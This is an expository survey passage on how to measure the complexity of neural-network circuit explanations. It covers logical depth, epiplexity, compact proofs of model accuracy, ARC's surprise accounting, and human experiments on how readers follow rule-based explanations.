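A measure that rewarded only low depth would rank the lookup table first, although it is the worst explanation of the four. Reports of depth need to include the number of inputs each step combines, especially since people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* cites a theorem that gives some reason to expect that explanations with few inputs per step exist. The theorem is about functions with compositional sparsity, meaning they break down into a manageable number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, and deep networks of reasonable size can approximate any function that has it. But the theorem doesn't imply that a trained network uses such a breakdown, or that the pieces would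 mean anything to a person.

The number of inputs to a step can also be a poor measure of how hard the step is to understand. The head that averages bracket signals in Gao and colleagues' circuit may combine hundreds of tokens, but each contributes independently, so a reader doesn't have to think about combinations of them. A step with three interacting inputs could easily be harder.

Depth also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone familiar with induction heads can treat the previous-token and induction heads as a single step. Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, study a similar effect in databases that answer logical queries. They define the depth of an answer relative to the facts already available. Storing an intermediate result shortens later derivations but lengthens the description of the database, so it is worthwhile only if enough queries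 use that result. Introducing a term such as "S-inhibition head" in a circuit explanation involves the same tradeoff. Qiu and colleagues also compare depth from the stored facts with depth from a core that contains no redundant facts. This core isn't unique, because it depends on the order in which they check the facts for redundancy.

### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

So far we have counted the steps in a given explanation. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, instead measures how long the shortest description of something takes to run. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) stresses that this is the running time of the shortest program, not the fastest one.

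A long string of 1s has a short program that finishes quickly, so it is shallow. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) gives the digits of π as a contrast. A short program can produce them, but only by doing a lot of arithmetic. A program that stores a million digits and prints them is faster, but it is over three million bits long.

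Bennett's full definition allows for programs that are nearly the shortest. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* could be compressed by at least *s* bits, so any quicker account of the object contains at least *s* bits of unnecessary assumptions.

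Duplicating an object barely changes its logical depth, which is a property we want from a complexity measure. But logical depth is even harder to calculate than program length. Bennett notes that we can prove with enormous effort that an object is deep, but we can never prove that it is shallow. In practice, researchers use substitutes; *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010), for example, uses the time it takes to decompress a file.

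For circuits, logical depth would help identify explanations that are short only because they leave the computation to the reader. "Run the model with these weights" is a short instruction for someone who has the weights, but following it takes millions of multiplications. An explanation can still be unfaithful whether its logical depth is low or high. If a network stores the answers to a hard calculation in its weights, the shortest program with the same outputs might compute them slowly, in steps that the network never performs.

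Nobody appears to have applied logical depth to a circuit explanation. The closest work concerns whole networks. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) conjectures that, among functions whose shortest programs are equally long, deeper networks compute the ones with greater logical depth, where depth counts only work that can't be done in parallel. It also argues that if every efficiently solvable problem could be solved very quickly in parallel, an input of a billion bits would need only about log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 30 steps. Networks with many more layers should then have little advantage.

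### Epiplexity

Another approach is to fix the time available and ask how long the description has to be. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do this by adding a time limit to the two-part code that Alice uses to send data to Bob. Among all programs *P* that run within time *T*, they take the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data *X* using its predictions. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can make use of, and the entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer.

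In practice, Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks as the programs. Their simpler estimate adds up the amount by which the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss. If a network's losses on successive examples were 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits, and its final loss were 3 bits, the estimate would be 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. This method is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

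One experiment shows how a time limit can make the best description longer. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that repeatedly update all at once, using a fixed rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and its two neighbours'. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide. Finzi and colleagues trained some transformers to predict a later row directly and others to work out the rows in between.

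With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity at first rose as the models got more compute. The researchers think these models were learning more and more kinds of patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, working through the rows suddenly worked better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly.

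The same could be true of circuit explanations. A reader with only an afternoon might be better off with a long explanation that names useful intermediate patterns, even if a short rule would be enough for someone who could run it on a computer. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures how much structure an observer still has to learn when given some other information. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. We could therefore judge a circuit explanation by how much it reduces the epiplexity of the model's outputs for a reader with a given amount of time.

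Nobody seems to have measured the epiplexity of a circuit. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* suggests epiplexity as a direction for future work, and *Video-Index* (2026) borrows the idea to design tests of video understanding. Measuring it for a circuit would require including the model's internal activations in the data, because otherwise two circuits with the same outputs would get the same score. The existing estimates also use a neural network as the observer. A network can absorb structure from millions of examples without putting it into a form a person could follow, so the epiplexity for a network may be a poor guide to the epiplexity for a human reader.

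## How short a proof does the explanation make possible?

Somebody who knows how a model works shouldn't have to try every input to find out how well it performs. Take the string-closing circuit, and suppose we want to be sure that it picks the right quote whatever the string contains. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens there are about 10³³ strings of ten tokens, so we can't run them all. But the explanation offers a shortcut. If the opening quote's attention score is at least *s* higher than any other token's can be, and the string has *n* other tokens, the opening quote gets an attention weight of at least

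e*ˢ* / (e*ˢ* + *n*).

For *s* = 8 and *n* = 10, this is 0.997. Finding *s* means going through the vocabulary once, which takes 2,000 checks instead of 10³³. (These numbers are invented, and tokens that contain quotes would need separate treatment.)

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) evaluates explanations by how short a proof they make possible. An explanation that captures real structure in a model should allow a compact proof of a bound on the model's performance, one much shorter than checking every input.

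### What counts as the length of a proof

Their proofs have two parts. One is a program *C*, which reads a model's weights and outputs a number. The other is a mathematical argument *Q*, which shows that for any model *M* of the right architecture, this number is never higher than the model's true average score:

*C*(*M*) ≤ E[*f*(*l*, *M*(*t*))].

Here *t* is an input, *l* is its correct label and *f* is the scoring rule. Gross and colleagues score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so *C* outputs a guaranteed minimum accuracy. To finish the proof for a particular model, they run *C* on its weights. The complete proof is *Q* plus a trace listing every step of that run.

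The length of the trace serves as the length of the proof, because even the list of weights is much longer than any reasonable *Q*. This length is measured by the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, and by how fast that number grows with the size of the model and its input. The tightness of the bound is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

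It takes no work to prove that a model is right at least 0 per cent of the time. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most work. A good explanation should allow proofs that do better than a compromise between these two extremes. Its score is therefore a curve that shows the best accuracy bound available at each proof length.

The program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would do the most harm, rather than setting them to their averages as mean ablation would. They call this pessimal ablation. A wrong explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one.

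### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models get 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31 almost all the attention goes to the 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. The positions of the numbers also have a small effect on the output, as does a direct path from the last number that bypasses the attention head.

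The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, one is "cubic", and the other 100 are variations on a "sub-cubic" proof. The names refer to how the work grows with the size of the vocabulary. These are the average results for six of them, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
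|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores simplified | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

### What each piece of understanding saves

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. It relies mainly on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the earlier example, 12, 50, 7, 31, a mixture of 12s and 7s can't shift the head's output toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would by itself. If the model is right on every sequence made up of 50, 31 and copies of either 12 or 7, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore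 needs to consider only three distinct numbers at a time, however long the sequence is.

It also assumes the least favourable order instead of trying every one, which makes little difference because position hardly matters. Finally, it splits the model into contributions from attention, copying and the direct path. The program calculates a table for each contribution once and looks up the entries it needs, so it never has to run the whole model.

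To get from cubic to sub-cubic, the proof must avoid handling numbers three at a time. It can do this because the attention a number receives depends on its size and very little on the last number. The program sets a gap, say 5. If the largest number is 50, it treats all numbers up to 45 as one group and combines the most attention any of them could attract with the most harm any could do when copied, even if no single number does both. It also counts a sequence as a mistake if another number falls inside the gap, although the model may well get it right. These worst-case assumptions make the proof 16 times shorter but reduce the guaranteed accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent.

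The guarantee would be only 35 per cent without one further trick, which is to move the average of one effect into another before looking for the worst case of each. Suppose one effect adds a number *y*, between 0 and 10, to the score of the right answer and another subtracts it, so they cancel. A program that finds each worst case separately will take *y* = 0 for the first effect and *y* = 10 for the second, and calculate that the score could fall by 10. Moving the average first reduces that worst-case fall to zero.

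The last two proofs in the table use a more specific fact about attention, that the matrix of attention scores is close to rank one. This 64 × 64 matrix has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to, and its strongest pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Using this fact halves the number of unexplained dimensions, but it would shorten the proof only in larger models. In a model this small, the extra calculations make the proof slightly longer.

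Among proofs of the same type, the bound is tighter for models that the explanation fits better. For one type of proof that treats the attention table as rank one, how close the table came to rank one accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between models. The trend reverses when all the strategies are considered together, and proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox. Short proofs need more understanding, but they also give looser bounds because compressing a model usually loses something.

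### Counting what is left to explain

Gross and colleagues also measure how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of free parameters still needed to determine the model's behaviour once we accept the proof's structural claims. A black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers has an unexplained dimensionality of 64 × 2 = 128. If there are several black boxes, we add their dimensions.

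Brute force treats the whole model as a black box that returns 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, dimensions. The cubic proof uses five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, so the total is 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

This number barely changes when the sequences get longer. The researchers trained another 604 models, some of them on sequences of up to 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would leave 2¹²⁶ dimensions unexplained and take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof still leaves only about 2¹⁴ dimensions unexplained, guarantees 88 per cent accuracy and runs in under two minutes. As with a D-RASP program, doing the same thing at more positions isn't counted again.

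But unexplained dimensionality is an incomplete measure of complexity. It counts only what the structural claims leave open, not how long or intricate the claims themselves are. It can also exceed the number of weights in the model. The cubic proof leaves 12,800 dimensions unexplained, while these transformers have only 8,320 weights. This happens because the tables are products of smaller matrices, and the count ignores the constraints this puts on their entries.

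Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right, since the same people designed all the proofs, and all for one task.

### Proofs about permutations

A proof can also help decide between competing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to combine permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, each network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

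Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations for networks of this kind. In one, each neuron responds the same way to all the permutations in certain sets, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found additional structure. In their explanation, the neurons form groups, and each group represents permutations by how they rearrange a small set of vectors.

They turned their explanation into a proof in four steps:

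1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of permutations for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

Step 2 takes little compute because of a symmetry. The score the idealised network gives an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a single run establishes the margin for all 14,400 pairs.

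The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but almost none for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks with poor bounds didn't fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons included in the explanation. Among the 55 networks without such problems, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

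The coset explanation gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network. Its claims about individual neurons are true, but it specifies too little about how the neurons work together. Ablation-style tests had not revealed this. When Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier researchers' interventions on a network that could not work the way the coset explanation describes, the results still supported the explanation.

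A bound of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because it may result from a poor translation of the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they translated the coset explanation. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because the proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong.

### Five hundred neurons and one integral

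The models that find the largest number have no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer whose MLP layer has 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but established the connection only by trying all the inputs.

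Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π, *c* is a possible answer, *k* is one of a few frequencies the model uses, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the right answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas. Instead of hundreds of separate neurons, a reader has one formula and a list of rectangles.

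The formula lets us bound the MLP's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without checking each input. Across the model's four frequencies, the proven upper bounds on relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors, found by brute force, are only 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because the rectangles aren't evenly spaced. Too much area in one place partly cancels too little in another, but the researchers don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so the proof assumes there is none.

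The result limits the error of one component but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the whole model. The method also works on other training runs. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more models and identified 100 that fitted the pattern well. The integral was a good approximation in most of these, and for those models the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

### Small errors that compound

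The main obstacle to making proofs compact is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Their attention table is the product of four matrices. Once they remove the strongest patterns, what remains looks like random noise. The noise barely affects the model, but a proof has to show this, and multiplying out the matrices takes time. The cheaper alternatives assume that the errors in the four matrices combine in the worst possible way. For one model, these are the limits that different methods put on how much the leftover noise could change the difference between two attention scores:

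| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Use only the largest singular value (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) of each matrix | about 43 |
| Bound the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Use only the overall size (the Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 |

On the same scale, an increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 7, so an error of 1.85 is harmless. But if the proof can only limit the error to 97, it can't rule out that the model attends more to a 40 than to a 50. The model and the explanation are the same in both cases, but the proof lacks a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short reason exists.

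More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Until then, somebody had to write each proof by hand. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the limit after the next is

*K*ε + δ,

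where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer has *K* = 2 and δ = 0.1. The limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 1.5 after four, and after ten it passes 100.

The researchers tested the approach mainly on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of δ comes from interactions between features, because a neuron's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. The proof allows one dominant feature per neuron and treats the others as error.

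In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total input to a neuron. When the researchers penalised interactions during training, that share rose to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction achieved when the crosscoder was trained with a suitable penalty, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Attempting compact proofs can therefore give researchers ideas for finding better features, even when the proofs fail.

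Another option is to change the model until it fits the explanation, which is the idea behind *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, a paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed it as forthcoming in 2025. They called compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but considered getting informative bounds for much larger models an open problem.

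### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside Gross and colleagues' paper, explains that a proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no sign of a pattern that would make this false.

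ARC proposes making a best guess by assuming that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. For example, the best guess for how often each digit appears in π is one time in ten. Researchers already reason like this about circuits. If one neuron detects curves and passes the signal to another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless they have found one.

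For the models that find the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. But a heuristic explanation doesn't guarantee its conclusion, which may change when somebody discovers more structure, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on one rare input.

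### Surprise accounting

Heuristic explanations need a different score, since they don't produce bounds. ARC's proposal is to add up two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Something with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound.

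ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. (This is a logic circuit, not part of a neural network.) The inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates arranged in a tree, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each successive explanation adds one observation:

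| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat each output as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits.

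The NOT gates matter because they make the two halves tend to disagree. Noting that each of 15 pairs of matching gate inputs fits this pattern takes 15 more bits. An OR of two signals that tend to disagree is TRUE slightly more often, 78 per cent of the time. The last observation, that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. It completes the explanation because one of two opposite outputs must be TRUE.

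The third row shows a weakness in using the score to guide a search. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final explanation, but by itself it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who kept only observations that clearly improved the total might discard it.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length in that both add the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed for what it leaves unexplained. ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters. But surprise accounting counts different things. A message describing the outputs could be just "always TRUE", which takes very few bits and doesn't explain why the outputs are always TRUE.

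Describing the circuit gives yet another result. The circuit involves 45 yes-or-no choices: AND or OR at each of 15 gates, and NOT or no NOT at each of 30 gate inputs. Given 22 of these choices, the explanation determines the other 23. A description of the circuit would have to include the 22, because a receiver couldn't rebuild the circuit without them. Surprise accounting leaves them out, because the output would be TRUE whatever they were, and counts only the 23 that had to be right. This is useful for explaining one behaviour of a large model, because most of the model's details don't affect that behaviour.

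The method also allows a lookup table to be an explanation. ARC accepts one as good enough if a network has memorised some facts and no other account of them has a lower total surprise. For real networks, ARC hopes to train explanations by gradient descent to minimise total surprise. A logic circuit with 15 AND and OR gates is much simpler than a real network, where it would be much less obvious which coincidences are independent of each other and how many bits of surprise each one adds.

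### Short traces and long programs

Unlike most of the measures we have considered, proof length can't reward simplicity without accuracy. An empty explanation gives a bound of zero, and a full trace of the model on every input gives the longest proof. Relabelling channels makes no difference.

The explanation compresses the calculation over all the inputs, not the program that performs it. Gross and colleagues' brute-force program has five lines and would be the simplest of their programs if measured by length of code. The main function in their most elaborate sub-cubic program has 37 lines and depends on several pages of lemmas. The longer program is worth writing because it does about 67 million times less work than the brute-force one.

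The measure leaves out *Q*, the argument, which is the part of a proof that a person would read. A computer can run 2²¹ operations in a fraction of a second, but a person may need days to follow the lemmas showing that those operations are enough. The cubic proof also reveals very little about how the model works. Gross and colleagues remark that only their later proofs, which simplify the attention scores, contain anything they could plausibly call an account of how the model attends to the largest number. Even those proofs don't depend on the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number, which is probably the first thing anyone explaining the model would mention.

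The result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same number of operations, using algebra rather than a new finding about the model. As with edge counts, the shortest proof found so far gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible proof.

Finally, a proof needs a theorem, so the model's behavior has to be stated formally. This is easy for "the output is the largest of the four numbers" or "the closing quote matches the opening one". But nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means to continue a story well or give sound advice, so there is not yet a theorem to prove for much of what language models do.

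## How much effort do people need to follow an explanation?

Researchers can calculate all the measures described so far without asking anyone to read an explanation. To find out whether a measure predicts how hard an explanation is to follow, they have to give people explanations that differ in known ways and test how well people follow them. Hardly anyone has done this with circuits. Apart from the studies of programmers, most of the evidence comes from studies in which people work with lists of rules or learn categories from examples.

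### Four outcomes

A common test is forward simulation, in which a reader uses an explanation to predict a model's output on a new input. The score is the percentage of predictions that match the model's output, whether or not the model is right. Researchers can also record how long each answer takes, how much study or practice people need before they can answer well, and how hard people say the explanation was.

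Response times and error rates can differ in whether they show that an explanation is hard, because people trade speed for accuracy. Someone who gets a harder explanation and wants to be right may take longer and make no more mistakes. If they have to hurry, they make more mistakes instead. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, report that people were much less accurate in pilot studies that set a time limit or asked for quick answers. They also warn that online participants may give better ratings to explanations that are quicker to use, because they earn more per hour if they finish sooner.

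Forward simulation also needs inputs where knowing the explanation changes the prediction. Anyone who knows Python can predict how a model will close `print("hello` without knowing about the circuit. A better test puts a stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list. Someone who knows only the task would expect one closing bracket, while someone who understands the bracket-counting circuit would expect two.

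### Predicting a model without understanding it

People can sometimes predict a model well without being able to say how it works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people jagged line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The AI chose class A if one short stretch of the graph contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. Participants didn't know this rule, and their only explanation was a heatmap that highlighted part of the graph. They predicted the AI's choice for 20 graphs with feedback, then for another 20 without it.

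One group saw heatmaps that highlighted exactly the stretch the AI had used. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that it only partly overlapped with that stretch. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
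| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

In the first group, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the test graphs correctly, but only 12 of them named the right rule. Of the other 11, nine described a different rule and two named none. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, since a pattern in an abstract graph is hard to describe.

Participants' sense of understanding was only weakly related to the accuracy of their predictions. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI works, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. Averaged over the four groups, none of participants' five ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy.

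The experiment also gives a practical reason to hold faithfulness equal when comparing the complexity of explanations. The heatmaps looked equally simple in all four groups, but accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower at 70 per cent overlap than at 100. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. If one circuit explanation is both simpler and less faithful than another, a difference in readers' scores could come from the difference in simplicity or in faithfulness.

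### Rules about aliens

The most detailed evidence on which kinds of complexity slow readers down comes from experiments with decision sets, which are lists of if–then rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested people on rules that supposedly came from an AI that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. The recommendations were for aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, and every question was about a different alien. Participants read the rules, a recommendation and some facts about the alien, then said whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

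Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analysed the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Lage and colleagues, the same team with one new member, later recruited 900 and analysed 367. They kept the original question and added two more. In forward simulation, participants had to make a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual question, they had to say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

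Both teams varied four things:

- the number of lines, from 2 to 10
- the number of terms in each line's conclusion, either 2 or 5
- the number of new concepts, from 1 to 5
- how often each condition appeared in the rules, up to 5 times

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules treat as a unit. For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and later lines would use "windy". In half of the questions about new concepts, the researchers left the concept unnamed and wrote out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied.

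The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly:

| Change | Narayanan and colleagues: meals | Narayanan and colleagues: medicines | Lage and colleagues: meals | Lage and colleagues: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
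| One more appearance of each condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

A new concept took more time than an extra line in every case, and five to six times as much in the later experiments. Repeated conditions had little effect, and it was not statistically significant in either version of Lage and colleagues' study. This fits the idea that a complexity measure should count repeated parts only once, and suggests that the number of distinct roles in a circuit may matter more to a reader than the number of edges.

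However, the comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair. Readers could skip a line that didn't apply to the alien, but every question required all of the new concepts. So the extra time may come as much from extra reasoning steps as from unfamiliar words. Defining a named concept also takes a line of its own.

These changes affected accuracy much less than response time. Lage and colleagues found that none of them had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues found a few small effects, not all in the expected direction. In the medicine version, accuracy fell slightly as they added lines but rose slightly as they added new concepts. Both teams had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the added difficulty mostly made people slower.

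People's difficulty ratings mostly tracked their response times. On Lage and colleagues' five-point scale, each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points, and each extra line raised it by about 0.05. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. Predicting what a model will do after someone ablates one of its heads is a counterfactual question, so readers might find it hard even if they can follow the intact circuit.

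Neither team expected people to be faster when concepts had no names. One possible reason is that readers could find the answer in one long line instead of looking up a definition and then applying it. The design of the alien questions may also have contributed. Each question had its own rules, and a named concept appeared only twice in Lage and colleagues' rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. In a long circuit explanation, however, "S-inhibition head" might appear dozens of times, and readers may use the term again in other work. The experiments are therefore a reason to avoid naming a component that comes up only once or twice, but not to avoid technical vocabulary altogether.

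### Grouping details and leaving them out

Two methods of shortening an explanation can help readers in different ways. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with an explanation, such as why a certain cactus grows slowly, and then classified six new examples without explanations.

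The researchers gave one group full explanations, a second group explanations simplified by removal, a third group explanations simplified by clustering, and a fourth group explanations simplified by both. Removal deletes details that make no difference to any of the examples. If every flower has spiky leaves, for instance, the explanation doesn't need to mention them. Clustering merges details that lead to the same conclusion, so "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".

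Among the 99 participants, the two groups with clustering classified the new examples more accurately than the group with full explanations, while removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both simplifications was significantly faster than the groups with full explanations or clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering helps understanding and removal saves effort. The evidence is fairly thin, since the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) and the removal group had 15 people.

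Neither participants' confidence nor their ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between the groups. These self-reports alone would have shown no significant benefit from simplifying the explanations.

If the results hold up, no single measure of length can predict both accuracy and speed, because clustering and removal both shorten the rules but have different effects. The clusters were unnamed, so readers benefited from the grouping without having to learn a new term. For circuits, the closest equivalent of removal is deleting the nodes with negligible effects that automatic pruning leaves behind. On this evidence, deleting them might save readers time without improving their predictions.

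### The shortest formula

Psychologists have also tested whether description length predicts how hard a category is to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) showed people drawings of amoebas with three or four features, each with two possible values, such as a large or small nucleus. Some of the amoebas belonged to a species and the rest didn't. Participants studied all of them for a fixed time, then saw them one by one and said whether each belonged.

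Feldman measured the difficulty of a category by its Boolean complexity, the number of letters in the shortest logical formula that picks out its members. In these formulas, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". For example, AB + AB′ has four letters, but it means the same as A, so its complexity is 1. AB + A′B′ (both or neither) can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

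Categories with three features and four members fall into six types. Earlier experiments found that type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman calculated their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches this order.

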